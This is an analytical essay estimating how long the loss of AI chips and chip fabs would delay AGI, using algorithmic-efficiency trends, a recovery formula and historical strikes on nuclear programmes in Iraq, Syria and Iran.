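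Fogbank is a smaller case in which a government actually lost a skill. The name refers to a secret material in the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made the material until 1989. When the United States later decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The resulting problems cost $69 million and caused at least a year's delay. Engineers at Los Alamos eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials. The new plant cleaned its materials better, which removed the impurity. The original workers never knew the impurity mattered, so even complete notes would have left it out.

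Matsuo describes how the fabs that Renesas inherited from three companies had developed different know-how, which made it difficult to move production of a chip between them even when the wafers and feature sizes matched. Renesas chose GlobalFoundries as its outside supplier partly because that company had taken over an old Hitachi fab that some Renesas engineers knew. Carmakers certify individual production lines, and Renesas can't easily change the equipment or the recipe afterwards. Engineers at a rebuilt fab would probably need months, perhaps a year or more, to rediscover what had made its earlier chips work.

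More than ten years passed between the end of Fogbank production and the attempt to restart it, and few people had ever known the process. Chip companies, by contrast, employ tens of thousands of engineers each, and most of them would still be of working age after three or four years. Many would have spent those years building the replacement fabs, which would keep them in practice. The loss of know-how would therefore add a little to the recovery time after a single act. It would add a great deal if somebody enforced a ban on fabs for twenty or thirty years, and enforcement might get easier as the old engineers retired.

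### A range

The estimate depends most on what else survives. If the toolmakers, the suppliers and most of the engineers survive, and governments pay whatever is necessary and waive permits, the first new leading-edge fab could plausibly reach volume production in about three years. That allows two years for construction, VerWey's figure, and another to get the process ready for volume production. At Arizona's pace it would take four to five years. AI chips would be available sooner if they were given priority or if some fabs could be repaired instead of replaced. A queue for tools, a war, or a dispute over who gets the first machines would delay them. The industry's leading-edge output would probably take five to eight years to recover fully.

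If the existing AI chips were also lost, developers would have to rebuild their stock. If that stock had been doubling every year, fabs would have been producing about 70% of it per year (ln 2 ≈ 0.7) at the time of the loss. Once they returned to that rate, they would need about 1.4 years (1/0.7) to replace everything.

Recovering from the loss of much of the tool industry and its skilled people too would be unlike any of the recoveries above. Developing the latest lithography machines took about two decades the first time. A second attempt would go faster because people would know which approach works, but some of the original know-how would be missing, as happened with Fogbank.

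Chip production alone would plausibly take three to eight years to recover, most likely about five, if the toolmakers and engineers survive, and ten to twenty years if they do not. These estimates do not count any gain from better algorithms.

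## How falling compute needs shorten a delay

Companies would probably take about five years to rebuild their fabs, and during that time researchers would keep looking for ways to do more with the remaining chips. Their gains would depend on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is a convenient test because people have kept training new models to match it.

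### What it costs to match GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which came to about $43,000 at the rental price of the time. By January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now publishes small training programs, could train a model that did slightly better than GPT-2 on the same 22 tests. The training took 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73. Karpathy gave these figures in a note quoted by Willison (2026), and put the fall in cost at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

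As of 4 March, the fastest recorded training run for *nanochat*, Karpathy's public project, took 2.02 hours and cost about $48, or nearer $15 on the spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount. Most of the speedup since January came from switching to better training text. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects automatically, lists a run of 1.65 hours on 14 March. The model is still very weak by current standards, and Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

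Only part of the 600-fold saving would help somebody who had lost their chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, looked at an earlier reproduction that cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. He estimated that a dollar bought about ten times as many operations in 2024 as in 2019. Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations as OpenAI, because he had better text and didn't pass over the same text many times. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two mainly to keeping the chips busier, though he warns that his inputs could easily be off by a factor of four. Cheaper hardware doesn't help when nobody can buy it, and taking a factor of ten out of Karpathy's 600 leaves 60, or about 1.8-fold a year.

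The NanoGPT speedrun gives a cleaner measure, because the hardware never changes. It is a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. That is more than sixfold a year, but many of the entries used techniques that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to direct imports, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and only 1.6 to ideas that contestants invented. The contestants were mostly catching up with several years of research. Gundlach spreads the gain over the whole period since 2019, which gives about 1.6-fold a year with the training text held fixed, or about 2.2-fold with better text.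 Some of the techniques probably wouldn't work on a large model.

### Faster estimates for larger models

Researchers first measured this trend in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the operations needed to train a model to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

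The usual estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted a standard body of text. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of about five to fourteen months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

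Their method assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower than they estimated.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and others use a common scale of capability to estimate how fast compute needs fall. Their main method gave about sixfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold across families of models. They also compared models of similar capability to see how much less compute the later ones used. This gave anything from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about ten, and they call the method quite unreliable. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending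 that one month to a full year would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

The highest estimate in serious use is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, Aaron Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted most gives a 60-fold fall, which means the requirement halves every two months. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Commenters on the paper thought this was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and test questions leak into training data. Both would make later models look more efficient than they are.

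Scher's figure measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, because a latecomer can use distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute Google had used to train BERT.

After a loss of chips, developers could still use this shortcut, but only to reach the level of the best surviving model. So a rate of 16 or 60 may be right for estimating how soon someone with few chips could match the best model from before the loss. A much lower rate is right for estimating how soon anyone could train a better model, as AGI would have to be.

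Ho's own guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He seems uneasy about this estimate because it implies that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs look rather alike. He thinks that better training data explains much of the gain and that some of it appears only in very large training runs. If so, a good part of the measured progress depends on having many chips.

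### The files that would be left

Developers who lose their chips still have their training methods. Karpathy's whole procedure for training a GPT-2 is in one public file, licensed for anyone to copy. Methods also spread from small projects to large ones. Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, first became widely known through the speedrun. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu later used it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's models.

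Weights last just as well. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have open weights, so copies of both are in many countries. Companies that keep their weights secret also store them on ordinary drives, which someone trying to destroy AI chips would have no particular reason to destroy.

The open models that survived would be quite good. DeepSeek came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and apparently with less training compute, which fits the fast rates above, especially if distillation helped. Models that run on home computers are further behind, but they are catching up too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that runs on a good home computer, does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3 did in 2020, though the two took about the same amount of compute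 to train. From this comparison, Epoch AI derives a two- to fivefold gain in training efficiency a year.

Surviving weights would be harder to use than they are now, because people running models would compete for the same few chips with people training new ones. Some recent progress makes this worse. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gain about as much on some tests as they would from ten times more pre-training compute, but they use more compute each time someone runs them.

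### Research needs chips too

All of these rates come from years when developers kept adding chips, and researchers need chips to find better methods. If progress depends heavily on chip supply, losing many of them would slow the improvements that are supposed to make up for the loss.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, with effects taken from the literature, added less than another tenfold. The improvements also overlapped, so making all the changes together gave a measured gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted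 by multiplying their separate effects.

The missing gains appeared as the models grew. The team compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy accuracy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extended to the size of training runs in 2023, the trend gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text gives another 3.7-fold at that size, and everything else gives about 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to a gain of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

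Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year, using more chips each time but no new methods. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as training runs get bigger. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not grow at all. This kind of progress comes only from larger runs, so it would stop as soon as the company lost its chips.

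Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas are good. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and concluded that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Researchers with only small clusters might have discarded some of those ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which many innovations "look good at small scale" but fail at large scale.

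Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whatever their cause, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is plausible but rests on a long extrapolation. Their largest experiments used around 10^18 operations and their LSTM runs fewer than 10^17, while the 2023 runs they were trying to explain used about 10^22. They didn't test better training data themselves, and their account stops in 2023, before most of the work on reasoning models.

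Economists treat this as a question of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can replace compute. In its basic model they can do so easily, so a few thousand skilled researchers with few chips would keep up a good pace after a loss of compute. In a second model, which allows for frontier experiments growing larger over time, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips, so progress would fall roughly in step with the compute available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu had little data and don't claim to have settled which model is right.

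AI agents now do some of this research, but they don't avoid the problem because they also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists the compute that runs the agents as a possible bottleneck, alongside compute for experiments, compute for training and human labour. After a loss, all three uses of compute would have to share a much smaller stock. An experiment by the company Prime Intellect in May 2026 gives an idea of how much compute agents use for a small improvement. Its agents made about 10,000 training runs for one track of the speedrun, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At $3 an hour, a typical price for the slightly older H100, that comes to about $42,000, almost exactly what it originally cost to train GPT-2.

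On the other hand, 14,000 hours is only nineteen months of work for one chip. Even a world with a hundredth of its chips could do a lot of research at that scale. Engineers would have more time for it, too. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a lot of engineering goes into keeping chips busy as they get faster and clusters get larger. From outside this looks like no progress, because the chips are about as busy as they were the year before. With no new chips to adapt to, these engineers could presumably concentrate on reducing the number of operations needed instead.

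I think this evidence suggests that the yearly gain after a large loss would be well below sixfold, and quite possibly below threefold, but that there would still be some gain. A 1.5-fold gain is a reasonable slow case because it is close to what Gundlach found for small models.

### Working out the delay

Suppose that a share *r* of the world's AI compute survives, that nobody makes new chips, and that efficiency multiplies by *a* every year. After *t* years, developers have *r* × *a*^*t* times the effective compute they had on the day of the loss. They have recovered when this equals 1, so the recovery time is

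*t* = ln(1/*r*) / ln(*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If one per cent of the compute survives, efficiency has to improve a hundredfold. That takes 4.2 years at threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 11.4 years at 1.5-fold.

Years until recovery, if nobody makes new chips:

| Share of compute that survives | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
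| 50% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Destroying more compute adds little further delay, as the table shows. If compute needs fall threefold a year, destroying 90 per cent of the world's AI compute causes a delay of 2.1 years. Each further 2.1 years would require finding and destroying 90 per cent of whatever compute remained. The last few per cent would presumably be the hardest to find.

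If AGI needs *k* times the effective compute that developers had on the day of the loss, they must wait a further ln(*k*)/ln(*a*) years after recovering to that level, for a total of ln(*k*/*r*)/ln(*a*) years. For *k* = 10, the further wait is 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year. The delay to AGI is shorter than the total wait, because developers would have needed some of that time even without the loss. Suppose that their stock of chips had been doubling every year while efficiency tripled, so that effective compute grew sixfold a year. They would then have reached AGI in 1.3 years. With one per cent of their chips and no new ones, they need 6.3 years, so the loss delays AGI by five years.

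All this assumes that nobody makes new chips. If the fabs survive, developers recover sooner. A stock that grows at a steady percentage rate adds as much in each doubling time as it held at the start, so fabs that kept their output on trend would replace the entire stock within one doubling time, even if every chip had gone. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or doubled every six months. The total stock has probably grown more slowly, because developers have also been putting a larger share of it into their biggest runs. If the stock doubles once a year, the fabs would take a year to replace it, but developers would recover sooner because their methods would improve in the meantime. They would recover in about seven months if compute needs fell threefold a year, and in nine to ten months if they fell 1.5-fold.

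Destroying the chips and leaving the fabs would therefore buy less than a year on these figures. The replacements would also be better than the old chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in compute per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, on top of the gain from algorithms. (For both reasons, any treaty that limited compute would have to lower its limit regularly.)

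Losing both the chips and the fabs is the worst case for developers, but new chips and better methods then help each other to speed recovery. If the fabs take five years to return and one per cent of the chips survive, developers whose methods improve threefold a year recover after 4.2 years, before the new fabs deliver anything. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, developers have 7.6 per cent of their old effective compute after five years, but each new chip then does as much as 7.6 did before the loss. If the fabs restarted at their old output, and the stock had been doubling yearly before the loss, developers would finish recovering about two months later. Real fabs build up their output gradually, so a year is more realistic. The 11.4 years in the table would require somebody to keep the fabs closed. A single act against both chips and fabs would probably delay developers for between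 two and a half and six years, if the toolmakers and engineers survived.

### Where the formula could be wrong

The constant *a* is the weakest part, because halving the growth rate doubles the recovery time and nobody has measured the rate in an industry that has just lost most of its chips. Taken literally, the pessimistic answer from Whitfill and Wu implies that progress would fall in proportion to the surviving compute. A 99 per cent loss would then cut a threefold yearly gain to about 1 per cent a year, and developers would recover only when they had fabs again. I think this is too pessimistic, since many useful experiments are small.

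The rate could also go up. If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement would make them better researchers, and progress might accelerate. Ho doubts that this would go very far, mostly because of compute, but he still puts about a 15 per cent chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. A gain that large would make up for losing all but one chip in 100,000. But the surviving chips would have to run these AI systems and test their ideas, and it's hard to see how one chip in 100,000 would be enough.

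The formula treats surviving chips as permanent, but chips fail. If a tenth of them failed every year, the 4.2 years would become 4.6 and the 11.4 years would become 15.3. Owners can offset some of this by using more of their chips for training. If training had used a quarter of all AI compute before the loss, and a government devoted every surviving chip to it, developers would have four times as much training compute as the formula assumes. That would shorten the delay by 1.3 years if compute needs fell threefold a year.

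Two acts that destroyed the same share of the world's AI chips could also cause very different delays, depending on who had the surviving chips and how concentrated they were. One per cent of the world's AI compute might be enough for a very large training run if it were in one place, but nearly useless if it were spread across thousands of university basements with eight chips each. An act that spared one big data centre by mistake would leave its owner in a far stronger position than any rival, with no obvious reason to wait for the others.

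### If AGI needs very little compute

The arithmetic so far depends on AGI resembling today's models and needing at least as much compute. Byrnes, who studies how an AGI might work on the same principles as the human brain, doesn't expect the methods behind current language models to produce AGI. He thinks somebody will discover a more brain-like way of learning, and that the resulting AI might need about one chip, or less, to do what one person does, including the compute for learning as it goes. Brains show that general intelligence can run on very little power, but not that anyone can build a chip-sized equivalent soon.

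If he is right, *k* is far below 1. If AGI needs a thousandth of the effective compute that developers have now, and one per cent of the chips survive, developers have ten times what they need on the day after the loss. The formula then gives a negative wait, but developers still lack the idea they need. Destroying chips might even lead more people to look for it, since they could no longer make progress just by training larger versions of their existing models.

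The usual reply is that the first working version of a new technology tends to be inefficient. Even if AGI could eventually run on a gaming computer, people would probably build it first on a large, expensive cluster and work out how to shrink it afterwards. On this view, somebody with a big cluster would have an AI that automates much of AI research a year or more before anyone could train a superintelligence at home. Losing the chips would therefore still delay the first AGI.

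The history of language models supports the reply, since the biggest gains seem to have come from changes that helped only at scale. But that history covers about a decade and essentially one family of methods, so it is weak evidence about a method nobody has found. I suspect the reply is right more often than not. Where it is wrong, a ban on large clusters would fail along with the one-shot act, and an enforcer would have to control ordinary computers or the research itself.

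## Strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

The recovery times for AI are only calculations so far, but governments have attacked nuclear plants to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons, and the owners have had years to respond. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. A computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2009, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

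A nuclear bomb needs plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from centrifuges. These are fast-spinning machines that concentrate the rare kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, sends inspectors to check. A strike can set a programme back by destroying equipment, but it can also change how much the inspectors can see.

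### Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed to sell a research reactor, which became known as Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979 and damaged the reactor cores before delivery. In September 1980, days into the Iran-Iraq War, Iranian jets bombed the reactor site in Iraq but did only minor damage, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. On 7 June 1981, in the third attack on the project in just over two years, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor before it had ever run.

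Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the resulting delay at up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the raid only delayed Saddam Hussein, but by just enough that he had no bomb when the Gulf War came, and that the sanctions and inspections that followed kept him from ever getting one.

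Reiter, a political scientist, argues that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb, because Osirak would not have produced one. Israel's estimate of its output came to about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. An IAEA official thought one bomb every four years was possible, and the US Congressional Research Service thought a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The last two estimates assumed that Iraq evaded every inspection, which would have been hard. French technicians were always at the reactor and filed daily reports. Making plutonium would also have used up extra fuel, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. (Iraq had agreed to the French presence only until 1989, so this protection might have weakened later.)

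Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that IAEA inspectors would keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their plants. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports a smaller increase, tenfold, in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak stood.

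The raid may not have caused all of that growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade. Reiter also reports that in December 1979, well before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used newer Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons programme until the raid triggered one. In an earlier article, quoted in the New Statesman, she wrote that by September 1981 the new programme had its own organisation and staff, and ample funding.

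Some American officials had expected this. In August 1981 analysts at the State Department judged that the raid had temporarily limited Iraq's access to materials and technical help but might have strengthened its interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case that the raid worked. He argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which brought technical and supply problems that Iraq had not solved by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Reiter thinks Tamsett underestimates how far Iraq had got. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and a plan for 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that it would have enough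 for two by 1995.

If Israel's estimate was right and inspectors would have noticed nothing, Iraq could have had plutonium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, and the raid delayed this by eight to ten years. But Iraqi engineers had not finished designing the weapon by 1991, and they would have faced most of the same design problems with plutonium. Reiter thinks a working bomb was still some years away even without the raid. If so, the raid hardly delayed the bomb, because the project was held up by weapon design rather than a lack of plutonium.

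Iraq's programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Bombing alone did not end it, because American planners did not know about some of the sites. After the war, inspectors were shocked by what Iraq had built in secret. In January 1993, after Iraq had obstructed the inspectors, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant that the Gulf War had left largely intact. Sanctions and inspections, with gaps, kept the programme from restarting, and the United States found no active programme when it invaded in 2003. This weakens Pollack's defence of the raid, because the delay became permanent only through a war that nobody could have planned on in 1981.

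### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The reactor had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. As far as outsiders know, Syria never tried to build another, so this is the clearest success among the strikes.

The Syrian government never explained why it did not rebuild, and it denied that the building had been a reactor. The most likely reason is that Syria could not build one by itself. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state with very little nuclear industry may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may have trouble finding a supplier. Iraq had a research centre full of physicists and billions of dollars to give them. Syria had much less money, and its supplier was now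 under suspicion too. Building a second reactor would also have confirmed that the first building was one.

A civil war that began in 2011 made the question of rebuilding moot, and the government lost control of the area around the site for several years. Syria has gone nineteen years without a reactor of this kind, but the strike explains the first four much better than the rest. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, lists among the arguments against such strikes that a hostile regime may change if the other side waits. The Syrian government fell in December 2024, which supports patience but also supports buying time, since nobody in 2007 could have known whether Syria would finish a bomb first.

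### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Outside analysts estimated from successive IAEA counts that Iran removed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges there in the winter of 2009–10. Iran had spares, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

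American officials claimed a larger effect. In 2012 the New York Times reported an internal estimate that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. Some argued that Iran had gained on balance, because its engineers discovered weaknesses at Natanz and fixed them. Nobody can settle the dispute from centrifuge counts alone, since Iran might have installed its 19,000 centrifuges sooner without Stuxnet. Even a two-year delay would be modest for one of the most elaborate cyber operations ever discovered.

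*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites Stuxnet as evidence that the effects of cyberattacks are often temporary and reversible. Stuxnet's designers also had an easier job than military planners usually do, because they did not need particular centrifuges to fail at a particular time.

Diplomacy took far more centrifuges out of service. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran disconnected about 13,000 centrifuges, roughly two-thirds of its total, and accepted much closer inspection. It broadly kept to the limits until 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. Iran then expanded its programme well beyond its old size, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. The agreement was a limited, enforced halt that lasted about as long as both sides wanted it to.

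### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers struck nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Together the Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Officials immediately disagreed about how much the strikes had achieved. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked preliminary assessment from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a delay of only months, but on 2 July a Pentagon spokesman estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, US intelligence agencies then settled on an estimate that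 Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a bomb if it decided to, up from three to six months before the strikes.

These figures are less contradictory than they look. Trump was talking about buildings, while the intelligence estimate is the time Iran would need to make a first bomb, which depends on the uranium it has already enriched. A country can lose almost its whole enrichment industry and still be fairly close to a bomb if it keeps its enriched uranium.

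The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency and Western governments believe that most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, and the agency thinks that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were to visit the next day, when the attack began. By November 2026 they still did not know exactly where in Isfahan the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

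The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by late June 2025 for their safety. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that they had been ready to return for many months. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted in June that, as a result, the agency could not report how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or what had happened to the centrifuges. The 2025 strikes hid Iran's programme much as Osirak's destruction hid Iraq's, but Iraq's programme was only starting, while Iran's had most of the material for ten bombs.

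### The second war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two countries aimed mainly at conventional military targets, though Israel also hit several important nuclear facilities. Two months later, after a truce, US intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. This was partly because of the choice of targets and partly because neither government had destroyed or removed Iran's uranium.

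The truce did not end the fighting. In July, analysts at US spy agencies concluded that American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and that the two countries were stuck between war and peace, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. By late that month Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the war was also using up American military stocks and political support.

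In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) explains that the referral is largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto any sanctions. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Four days later Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy reports that in the previous quarter the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

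Grossi has seen no sign that Iran has tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition (November 2026). So the known plants have been out of operation for at least seventeen months, longer than Grossi and the leaked assessment suggested they might be. Iran may have decided that rebuilding is pointless while American and Israeli aircraft can strike again, or it may be waiting for a settlement. It may also be working in secret, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without inspectors.

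For the same reason, Iran since 2025 is not a clean test of how long the effects of a single strike last. The attackers struck again within nine months, then kept up the threat of more strikes. The record does show that repeated strikes can keep large buildings out of use, at a very high price, and still leave a stock of valuable material untouched.

### What made some setbacks last

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime strikes did worse because the attackers often missed, or did not know where the important targets were. Strikes worked best long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives them the least support. Reiter, in a monograph for the Strategic Studies Institute, found that preventive attacks generally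 fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that diplomacy has had moderate success.

The studies agree more than their summaries suggest, since "modest" and "generally unsuccessful" are both fair descriptions of a few peacetime strikes that caused short or disputed delays. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a strike from the effect of the kind of country that tends to be attacked, and governments probably attack only where they expect to succeed. Still, the cases differ in ways that help explain how long the setbacks lasted.

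Outside control afterwards seems to matter most. Iraq had inspectors and sanctions after 1991, and it stayed without a bomb. It had far less supervision after 1981, and its programme grew. During the Second World War the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a moderator for German reactors, and one air raid set back production by only a few months. They returned several times and finally sank a ferry carrying the remaining supplies, but it was Germany's defeat and occupation that ended the danger for good. (The Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials everywhere, was an attempt to get such control without defeating anyone.)

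The target's resources explain much of the difference between Iraq and Syria. Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor in each country, after which Iraq hired thousands of scientists and Syria apparently gave up. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a strike is most likely to end a programme in a state that has barely begun. In a state that is partway to a bomb, the results are mixed, because the bomb becomes more expensive but also more attractive as protection against another strike. A state that has mastered the whole process, as Iran had, may build a bomb sooner than it would have without the strike.

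Surviving people and materials matter as well. Saddam released Jafar from prison because of the Osirak raid. Iran's uranium appears to have survived both wars. Israel said it had killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran had trained many others over the decades it had run its programme.

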